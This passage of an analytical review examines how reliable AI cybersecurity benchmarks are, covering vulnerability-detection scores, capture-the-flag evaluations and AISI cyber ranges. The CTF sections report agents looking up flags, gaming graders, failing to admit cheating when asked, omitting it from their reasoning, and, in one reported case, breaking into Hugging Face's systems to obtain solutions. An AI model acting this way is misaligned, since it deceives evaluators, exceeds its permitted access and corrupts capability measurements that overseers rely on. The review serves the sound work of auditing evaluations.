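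Cichoń and Dmitruk tested two changes to the set-up that might have raised scores, and neither made much difference. PrimeVul's original settings limited a model's output to 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5.2 failed to reach a verdict in 19% of its attempts under that limit. Raising the limit to 32,768 tokens increased its share of correct pairs by only about two points, which is within the margin of error. Having another language model read the verdict from the full answer made almost no difference for the typical model. The researchers used only one prompt, so they can't rule out that a different one would have helped.

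*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) also found models that flagged too many functions as vulnerable. About half of the 150 C, Java and Python functions in its test were vulnerable, but four leading models each flagged between 60% and 69% of them all. The problem was worst in C, where four of six models caught at least 95% of the flaws but no more than 58% of each model's warnings were correct. The researchers' company builds a rival model that ranked first, so the ranking calls for some caution, but the flag rates agree with the paired results.

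Their models separated vulnerable from safe functions much better than the models in the paired tests did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 43% of the safe functions, a difference of 49 points. On paired data this difference equals the net score, and the highest net score on the pooled set was 22 points. Unrelated functions differ in many ways, and a model can use those differences whether or not they bear on security. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so paired functions give a model fewer differences to use.

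### Why both versions get the same answer

Of the 68 models, 64 gave the two versions of a function the same answer more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently. Their answers therefore weren't random, but depended mainly on the text that both versions share. Many functions that needed a security fix handle memory or outside input, and they may still look dangerous after the fix.

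A model could give the same answer for a flawed function and its fix because it reacts to risky-looking code without analysing it. It could also analyse the code correctly and then misjudge whether it is vulnerable. Liu and Gao (2026) found some evidence for the second explanation in *Trusting the Tool*. They had one of DeepSeek's models audit 30 PrimeVul pairs step by step, and it got 10 pairs right. They read its answers and found that its statements about individual pieces of code were almost always correct. Its errors came from what it left out and from its final judgement.

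Some pairs may also be impossible to judge because the code that decides the answer is in another function, as it was in Risse and colleagues' sample. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs, so we don't know how far the models are below a realistic maximum.

### A probe that may use a cue of its own

Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether the models contained information about the flaws that didn't show up in their answers. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a function was vulnerable. They tested the probe on projects left out of its training and counted a pair as correct if the vulnerable version got the higher score.

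The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always called the shorter version vulnerable would have beaten the probe on the full set. The researchers therefore picked out 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the probe ranked a median of 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that used word counts. The verdicts of six models, converted to the same scale, were right between 50% and 57% of the time.

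The probe may have learned a shortcut, so its results don't establish that the models can tell which version is flawed but fail to say so. It is itself a learned detector, trained on labelled pairs and tested on more pairs of the same kind. Security patches tend to add code, often a check on a size or a pointer, and the probe could have learned that the version with more checks is usually the fixed one. On 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, its median fell to 55%, close to chance.

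An added check is sometimes the whole fix, so a probe that recognises one isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. It is taking a shortcut if it responds to any extra `if` statement rather than only to a check that protects the dangerous operation. Researchers could test this by adding an irrelevant check to the vulnerable version, much as Das and colleagues added dead conditions to SARD functions. If the probe then ranked that version as safer, it would be relying on a superficial cue.

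Even if a probe did detect the flaw, that wouldn't show that the model uses this information. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that testing this would require changing the relevant activations and checking whether the verdict changes. The probe's accuracy on the full set was also nearly the same, between 76% and 83%, for models with very different verdicts, so it does little to explain what distinguishes a good model from a bad one.

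### File names, comments and decoys

Single functions leave out some cues that a model would see in practice, such as file names. In *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called ArenaJS from 1,437 pairs of JavaScript project versions, one from before a security fix and one from after. They scored seven commercial models in two ways. To score at the project level, a model had to report a flaw of the right type, and to score at the function level, it also had to name the right file and function.

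Project-level F1 was 10 to 18 points higher on the original code. Fei and colleagues attribute the gap largely to surface features such as file names (`auth.js`), import statements and comments. The gap alone can't establish this, because any answer that passes the stricter test also passes the easier one. They base their claim on an analysis of the models' errors. In one case, GPT-5-Codex correctly reported that a project was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, but it attributed the flaw to a function that built its queries safely.

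The altered versions of the projects are better evidence. One version was obfuscated, which means that software had scrambled names and structure while keeping the program's behaviour. Another had harmless calls to dangerous-looking functions, and a third had false comments such as a claim that the code had passed a security audit. These are the project-level F1 scores of five of the models:

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Decoy calls | False comments |
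|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 33.5% | 20.0% | 34.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 35.9% | 17.2% | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 34.7% | 26.7% | 15.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 22.9% | 17.2% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.3% | 22.4% | 5.8% | 27.5% |

False comments don't change the code, so the drops of six to nine points for Claude 4.5 and the two GPT models show that the comments influenced those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained one. The obfuscation results are harder to interpret because obfuscation hides names but also makes code more difficult to understand. Gemini lost only 3.1 points under obfuscation, so it can't have depended much on variable names, though it may still have used file names, which the obfuscation seems to have left unchanged.

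All five models did badly with the decoys. Tracing where the data in each call came from would have shown that the decoys were harmless, because their inputs were fixed in the code. The models probably didn't do this reliably, though the extra code also made each project longer, which may have hurt their results. Fei and colleagues gave the models 60 seconds per request, which leaves little time to trace data through a project. They also counted every warning about a fixed project as a false alarm, although a real project may well have other flaws.

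Liu and Gao ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 916 PrimeVul pairs. They gave models notes from a static analyser, some true and some invented, about operations in the function. False notes saying that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely saying that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and models disputed them far more often. So the models could verify a note against the code, but they were less likely to do so when it said the code was safe.

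Believing a false note from a tool is more excusable than trusting a file name, since people rely on their tools too. But in this experiment the models also had the function itself, which contradicted the note. The evidence on comments is also mixed. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, though the study had only 100 samples.

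### Where the 10.5% comes from

The claim in *OpenAnt* that accuracy is 10.5% higher on synthetic code than on real code goes back to Khare, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities*. They tested 16 language models on 1,000 samples from each of five datasets, half of them vulnerable. The figure compares the best result on each dataset:

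| Dataset | Type | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark | Synthetic | CodeLlama-13B | 60% |
| Juliet Java | Synthetic | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% |
| Juliet C/C++ | Synthetic | Qwen-2.5-14B | 65% |
| CVEFixes Java | Real | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57% |
| CVEFixes C/C++ | Real | Qwen-2.5-32B | 56% |

The synthetic average is 67% and the real one is 56.5%, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. A different model came first on each dataset, so the gap doesn't measure how far any single model's score would drop. All of these models are also several generations old.

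The gap is small compared with the drop in a detector's score on a different dataset. Khare and colleagues trained LineVul on Big-Vul, where its F1 was 0.92, and then ran it on the real C and C++ samples from CVEFixes. It called almost everything safe, so its F1 fell to 0.02 and its accuracy was 50%. When they trained it on Juliet instead, it flagged almost everything as vulnerable, and its accuracy was again 50%.

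The low scores on Juliet are more informative than the gap. Khare and colleagues removed names and identifiers that gave away the answer, but they don't describe removing the calling pattern that Germano and colleagues found in Juliet's safe files. If the pattern was still there, a simple script that checked for it could have scored close to 100% on the C and C++ files. The best language model scored 65%, so it can't have been relying on that pattern. CodeQL, a static analyser, also beat the best model on Juliet's Java code, by 94% to 76%.

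Newer models may be different. According to *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025), GPT-4o scored 90.7% on Juliet's C and C++ code, while most models in the study were right only about half the time before extra training. GPT-4o might be better at reading short programs, or it might have memorized the suite, a possibility that *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) raises about its own Juliet results. Testing GPT-4o on renamed Juliet cases with altered fixes would help separate the two explanations.

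Injecting synthetic flaws into real code doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark built this way from GitHub code, and lists sudden changes of style at the injected lines as a possible cue.

Khare and colleagues also report that asking models to trace data step by step raised F1 on real code by as much as 0.18 on average, but accuracy hardly changed. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples, F1 can rise that much at constant accuracy only if the models flag more code. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from more flagging, although the prompt did produce more useful explanations.

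### Models with context and tools

A defender of these models would object that competent reviewers don't look for flaws by reading one function and answering yes or no. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how an agent can read the calling code and run tests to check whether a suspected flaw is real. A low score without those tools would then be weak evidence of what the model can do with them.

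The paired results give this reply some support. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 had almost the same net score, and the best open model, with 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3. A test that can't separate models of such different sizes is probably missing much of what the larger ones can do. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a system by Wang and Huang that got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right, several times the best score of any single model. The system uses several agents and first works out a description of how the code should behave.

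The reply doesn't support the published F1 scores, though. If a single function often isn't enough to show whether it is flawed, an F1 of 0.67 on single functions can't be evidence that a model judged them well. Some people also use models in roughly this way, for instance to screen code quickly before a person reviews it. A model that flags 88% of functions, including most of those just fixed, would save the reviewer very little work.

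### The transfer conditions for function-level scores

The detectors' record is a fair warning about F1 scores on balanced sets of single functions, even though the mechanism is partly different. Habitually answering "vulnerable" inflates F1 in much the same way as relying on a cue. The low net scores show that the models couldn't have judged most of those functions properly. Habitually answering "vulnerable" is also useless in real software, where almost every function is safe.

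Scoring by correct pairs avoids this problem, because a model that flags every function gets no pairs right. Four of the five released benchmarks were public before any of the 68 models came out, so the models could have seen the answers in training. But memorization can't have helped much, since no model got more than 24% of the pairs right on any of the five. GPT-4 got 13% on PrimeVul in 2024, and the seven models in the 2026 comparison got between 7% and 18%.

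ArenaJS is closer to the detectors' situation. A model can use file names and comments as cues without having trained on the benchmark, and it can get project-level credit for a right answer even when it identifies the wrong function. But real projects also have informative file names, so a model that uses them to decide where to look may keep some of that advantage in real work. The false comments are more worrying because an attacker who contributes code can write any comments they like.

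## Agents that look up answers in hacking challenges

An AI agent working on a capture-the-flag task can find the answer during the test, unlike a learned detector, which picks up its cue in training.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's past test records and sorted the cheating they found into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic check without doing the task the check is meant to verify.

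Contamination on hacking tasks mostly happens when the agent finds a published walkthrough online or the answer somewhere in the test system. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it. CAISI points out that solutions can leak in these ways even if the task is newer than the model. Keeping the test out of the training data therefore doesn't prevent these leaks.

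### The same tasks under three sets of rules

*Every Model Cheats*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven developers on the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each agent had a command line, web search and up to 30 minutes per task. Each agent attempted the tasks three times: with no rule about shortcuts, with a rule against looking for the answer, and with a stricter rule that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

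The researchers then audited every run. A language model read the full record, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. A run counted as cheating if the agent searched for the named challenge or competition, or looked for the flag in its own test environment, even if it found nothing. Reading up on a general technique did not count. The researchers left out Grok 4.20's runs under the first rule because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything, leaving 1,495 records.

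| | No rule | First rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Clean solves | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean-solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with any cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

Without a rule against looking up solutions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. "Cheating" is a harsh word here, since the agents had a search tool and nobody had told them not to use it this way. The word fits better under the stricter rule, where eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating.

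The rules cut the number of runs with a prohibited web search from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched the test system for the answer rose from 15 to 20. An evaluator can prevent web searches by blocking the internet, but the answer also has to be kept off the test system.

Dreadnode sells security software, and the researchers used its tools to run the tests, so it benefits if evaluators conclude that scores need auditing. The company's blog version of *Every Model Cheats* is also less cautious than the paper. It reports that the rules increased cheating in four models, whereas the paper finds that such increases can't be distinguished from chance. But the paper gives results for every model and condition, so readers can check its main conclusion.

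### How many of the cheated tasks were within reach

The paper concludes that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times. It gets this figure by dividing a model's passes by its clean solves, which assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of the tasks it cheated on. The results under the two rules suggest that it could have solved many of them.

Across the 21 models with valid runs in all three conditions, cheated passes fell from 75 to 30 with the first rule in place, and clean solves rose from 130 to 174. Total passes hardly changed, from 205 to 204. If cheating had been the only way to pass those tasks, the total should have fallen by about 45. The models seem to have looked up answers that they could often have worked out.

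The stricter rule removed another 22 cheated passes, but this time the number of clean solves stayed at 173, so the models probably could not have solved some of those tasks without help. About 36% is a reasonable estimate of what the models could solve under these limits. By that estimate, the original pass rate was 5 or 6 points too high, and the clean-solve rate was about 10 points too low. In the formula for inflated scores, this gives a *q* of about 0.1, compared with about 0.95 for a detector that relies only on its cue.

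Individual models differ a good deal. In this table, the number in brackets is the number of clean solves among the passes:

| Model | No rule | First rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
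| Qwen 3-7 Max | 12 (9) | 10 (9) | 5 (5) |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 (2) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |

When no rule forbade cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on more than half of its passes and solved only 8 tasks cleanly. It solved 20 cleanly when a rule forbade cheating, so the earlier 8 greatly understated its skill. GPT-5.4's score was supposedly inflated fivefold, but it solved 9 tasks cleanly under the first rule, almost as many as the 10 it had passed without one. Grok 4.3's score may really have been inflated, although its numbers are too small to be sure.

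Each model attempted each task only once per condition. When neither run involved cheating, the outcome still differed between conditions 18.9% of the time. The paper estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks through chance alone. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean solves to 20 is well outside that range. Its later fall to 14 is also outside the range, which suggests that a threatening rule may deter a model from legitimate work. However, a drop that size is less surprising when it is picked out from the results of 22 models.

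Looking things up can help a weaker agent much more. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added web search to an agent running on older models such as GPT-4.1, and its success rate on a set of public challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. Search also helped the agent in legitimate ways, so cheating doesn't account for the whole increase.

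How cheated runs are scored can matter even more on other kinds of test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheated runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

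### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Hamin and Edelman found that cheating had produced the solution in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, a figure they treat as a lower bound. *Every Model Cheats* cites a second audit, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Comparing the new figure of 37.1% directly with CAISI's 0.3% overstates the increase, because CAISI's percentage covers all runs, including failures. As a share of all runs, the new figure is 78 out of 506, or 15.4%.

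That still leaves a large gap, and several differences between the studies help explain it:

- CAISI counted a run only if the agent had solved the task by cheating. The Dreadnode researchers counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the named challenge, whether or not the search helped.
- Many of CAISI's models were much weaker. Only GPT-5 and o3, the more capable ones, succeeded by looking up solutions, in three cases and one case respectively.
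- CAISI's agents reached the internet through the command line or Python, while Dreadnode's had a search tool ready to use.
- Other evaluations may have included a rule against cheating. Under Dreadnode's stricter rule, cheating occurred in 5.9% of passes, which is fairly close to 3.4%.

The paper also mentions that it counts failed attempts. This affects the 33.0% of runs with a cheating attempt, but it can't explain the 37.1%, which covers only passes. Of the 167 runs with cheating and no rule, 89 failed, so looking for the answer often didn't produce it. Runs with cheating passed 47% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. Agents may have cheated more often on tasks they found hard, which would hide part of the benefit.

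In another audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the record contained an attack that would explain each of 1,056 flags. Six models had recovered these flags from four benchmarks. The audit found an executed attack for 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, people confirmed that the model had worked out the flag in its reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, and on Cybench this share was 31.0%.

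The task had directly exposed the flag in 151 of these unsupported cases, while agents looked up or remembered a solution in 17. The agents' framework had no built-in search tool, which probably reduced lookups. An agent that reads an exposed flag may not have broken any rule, in which case the fault is in the task. On very easy tasks, a proper attack and a shortcut can also look the same. Security researchers who judged a sample again without seeing the first verdicts agreed with 87% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place.

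Four of the seven developers in *Every Model Cheats* evaluate cyber skill, and none of the four reported auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In Dreadnode's test, which gave the same model one attempt per task, it solved 17 of the 23 tasks cleanly under the stricter rule. This is a strong result, but it leaves more room for improvement than "saturated" suggests.

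### Cheating rates in the UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute also measured how often models try to cheat on its own cyber tasks, each of which has a defined scope and rules. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model tested for cheating had tried it at least once. The institute used a language model to review the records and treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

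The first column below has the institute's figures, as given in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The others show how often the same models attempted to cheat in Dreadnode's test:

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | First rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – | – | – |
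| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – | – |

For the three models that both groups tested, AISI's cheating rates are close to those Dreadnode found with a rule in place. Neither group found a clear link between capability and cheating. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more, which would fit the large differences in how models respond to rules. More recent models cheat too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes cases in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions during tests by the company Irregular.

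These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't measure how far AISI's published scores are inflated. The institute's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they know of no case where cheating went undetected. No evaluator could claim much more, since none would know about a case they had missed. AISI's staff are still much better placed than the researchers who tested the detectors, because an agent's searches and commands leave a record that people can check.

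Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, because the model controls when it writes any.

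Some shortcuts take considerable skill, unlike the ones the vulnerability detectors learned. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models taking a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions. The models combined several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's live systems. Any ExploitGym score obtained this way would be worthless, but the break-in is strong evidence of the ability such tests are meant to measure.

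### Graders that accept the wrong attack

An agent can also pass without finding any solution if the automatic check is too loose. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications, and a program checks whether the attack had one of several listed effects. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a checklist of common faults to CVE-Bench and reported that fixing the faults cut the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

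They describe two faulty checks. The check for one type of database attack gave agents credit if a certain instruction appeared in the database's log, even if the database never carried it out. Another check was meant to test whether the agent could make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it also gave credit when the agent contacted the server directly. The researchers became suspicious of the second check because an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a difficult task.

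The faults are more certain than the size of their effect. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that the first repair affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, while the second affected three tasks and lowered them by up to 10%. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, count 40 tasks in a later version. If the earlier version also had 40, nine tasks would be only 22.5% of the benchmark and three tasks 7.5%, so the overall score couldn't have fallen by 32.5 or 10 percentage points. Either the percentages refer to something other than the overall score, or the task counts are incomplete.

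CAISI found a similar problem in its own version of CVE-Bench, where agents passed by gaming the grader in 4.8% of the logs. Some agents overwhelmed the server with data until it stopped responding, although the task was to make it fail through a particular vulnerability. This doesn't show that the agents could exploit the vulnerability, even though real attackers can also overwhelm servers. Reading transcripts will catch such passes, and a stricter check can prevent them.

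### Solutions remembered from training

Transcripts are much less useful for detecting memorized solutions, because a model that remembers a solution doesn't need to search for it, and its run will count as a clean solve. The 23 tasks in *Every Model Cheats* come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so published solutions could have been in the models' training data. A rule against searching doesn't stop a model from using a solution it remembers, so some of the 174 clean solves under each rule may have depended on memory.

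Milner and colleagues found one clear example of recall, in which an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyse, remarked that the challenge was "well-known", and then produced the correct flag. Human reviewers attributed 9 of the 1,056 flags, less than 1%, to recall. But this counts only flags that models produced from memory. A model that remembers the method and carries it out will leave the same kind of record as one that discovered the method.

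In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly by giving models only the descriptions of reverse-engineering challenges, without the files needed to solve them. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a beginners' competition. The published percentages imply a set of 27 challenges, so 7.4% is two flags. On harder challenges from NYU-CTF, no model produced a complete flag.

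The researchers also renamed challenges that the models had already solved and ran them again. On picoCTF, the models still solved at least 95%. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 solved 92%, OpenAI's Codex 81% and GPT-5 70%. The losses were largest on NYU-CTF, which showed the least sign of recall. If memory were the cause, one would expect the opposite. Chance is a better explanation for at least part of the losses. The researchers reran only tasks that a model had solved the first time, and it would probably have failed some of those on a second try even under their original names, especially the harder ones.

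Lee and colleagues told two older models, without web search, not to use anything they already knew about the specific challenge. The models solved 35 of 360 with this instruction, compared with 49 without it. The researchers see this as a sign of contamination, but a difference of 14 could easily be chance, and the instruction may also have made the models hesitate to use ordinary knowledge.

Agents in a live competition can't recall or look up published solutions, because none exist yet. Lee and colleagues entered their agents in five live competitions in 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU-CTF tasks from 2017 to 2023. The competitions' ratings suggest similar difficulty, but they are a coarse guide, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and memory. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026. Organisers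 can record how many teams solve each challenge, so evaluators could use that figure to match old and new challenges and check whether current models still do better on the old ones.

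## Simulated networks with and without a planted way in

A cyber range that an evaluator keeps private protects against published solutions about as well as a live competition does. But a range is synthetic, like Juliet. People chose its machines and their flaws, and those choices can leave cues.

### What a range can give away

AISI describes its earlier ranges as networks built by experts, with vulnerabilities arranged into chains of steps. Such a range always has a way through, so it always makes sense to keep trying. An intruder on a real network may spend days on a system that has no way in, and has to decide when to give up. Evaluators could test how much a guaranteed route helps a model by including a repaired version of the range, where the model should fail to get in. SARD's corrected programs serve a similar purpose for code analysers. Repaired versions are less needed for ranges,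 though, because a model gets credit only for breaking into a machine, not for claiming that it is vulnerable.

The author also chose the weaknesses, probably from kinds that security professionals teach and write about, so a language model will have read a lot about them. The network may also contain little else to distract the model. The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, so most of the machines probably matter to the attack, whereas in a company with thousands of machines most would lead nowhere. A model could do well by treating anything unusual as part of the route. Because the steps have an intended order, whatever the model gains from one machine probably helps it get into the next.

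The absence of defenders makes the task easier without pointing the model towards the answer. Unlike a cue, it gives no reason to doubt that the score reflects a capability, but that capability may not be enough on a real network.

### The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and gentic.news reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. In later testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3.

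Models also get partial credit. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. But the count only measures progress along the author's route, so a model that found another way through might miss some steps. AISI adds that when a model stalls, the step count doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

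A failure can be just as hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range with an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI therefore did not take the failure as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In the later tests, the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI drew a narrow conclusion in April, that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The possible cues barely weaken that claim, because small companies' networks do have well-known weaknesses and the model had to carry out every step of the attack itself. The cues would matter more if the claim were that the model could find its way through a large network where nobody had arranged the weaknesses in a chain. AISI could test that ability by adding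 machines that look promising but lead nowhere.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major test without a planted chain. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route through a company network that nobody deliberately left open. The designers had worked through the likely threats, and experts had reviewed the security.

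*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated machine for privileged administration, and automated protection on individual computers. Each model started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login. It was told only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems. To prove success, it had to recover the administrator's password in the scrambled form the system stores.

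| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The fastest run cost about $50 and took the five hours cited in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Some coverage contrasted this time with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that this compares attacking a network with building one.

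A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts may still fail sometimes. One with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. The contrast with The Last Ones is still very large, especially since Zero Energy was meant to be much harder.

### Why the Zero Energy result is stronger evidence

Zero Energy had no author's solution for the models to recognise or remember. Cybench's tasks, by contrast, come from old competitions with published walkthroughs, and The Last Ones has a route that its builders laid out step by step. In Zero Energy, an odd setting on a machine might have been an oversight that an attacker could use, or might have meant nothing. The models may have assumed that any test has a solution, but they couldn't have worked out what it was from that assumption alone.

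The check for success was also hard to pass without a working compromise, because the password data was unique to this network and too long to guess, and the models had no internet access. A model could have found a carelessly stored copy, as agents did when CAISI left a Cybench flag in a configuration file. AISI reports that the models instead "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This account depends on AISI's reading of the records, which matters because models often try to cheat in its tests.

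GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* it succeeded on 94% of short network-attack challenges, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%. Zero Energy separated the two models completely, so the range seems to require something that the shorter challenges don't test, which could partly be endurance. AISI allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

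The builder's design habits could still be a cue. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building its earlier ranges, so the old and new ranges share a builder and may share its habits. The company also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios. If an AI developer trained its models on some of them, those models could learn the habits, much as detectors learned Juliet's templates. This is only a possibility, and a model that had learned the habits would still have to carry out the attack. Even so, an evaluator could ask developers whose ranges they train on.

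### The setup error

AISI meant the models to break through the company's outward-facing machines before reaching anything inside. But the range's router was misconfigured, so the models could reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login, but Thesis9 reports that AISI compares this start to "assumed compromise", a test in which the attacker is assumed to start inside the network.

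The error can act as a cue because it helps a model pass without the skill that the opening stage was supposed to test. The pass counts in full even if the model skipped that stage. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck, but every run used the same faulty network, so all 23 successes could have benefited from the error.

The error didn't hand over the solution, though. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. For the two Astra models, it helps to divide the attack in two. Let *a* be the chance of getting from outside the network to a foothold, and *b* the chance of reaching the goal from there. The chance of completing the whole attack is then

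a × b

The Zero Energy runs are good evidence that *b* is high, at least from this unusual starting position, but they provide almost no evidence about *a*. If *b* is close to 1, the success rate from outside could be 90% or 10%, depending on *a*. The formula for inflated scores fails for the same reason. With the error in place, nearly every run passes whether or not the model could have broken in, so *P* and *q* are both close to 1, and c = (P − q) / (1 − q) approaches zero divided by zero.

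AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold. If the same models succeed nearly every time from both, the error made little difference to the result. If they also take longer from outside, the error mainly saved them time. If they fail from outside but succeed from the foothold, they can cross a hardened network but need help to enter it.

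For a clean comparison, AISI would need to use the same models and budgets and keep the rest of the network unchanged. AISI has published a technical report on the range, so models trained after December 2026 may have descriptions of the network and the router error in their training data, and the problem would no longer be new to them.

The answer bears on how dangerous OpenAI considers its own models. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold by, for example, devising and carrying out a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support that rating. They are strong evidence of novelty and of the ability to work from only a high-level goal, but weaker evidence of an end-to-end attack, at least if the attack has to start outside the network. The result is still important because real attackers often begin with a stolen password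 or an employee's infected computer. The headline of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is a reasonable reading of it.

### No defenders and no safeguards

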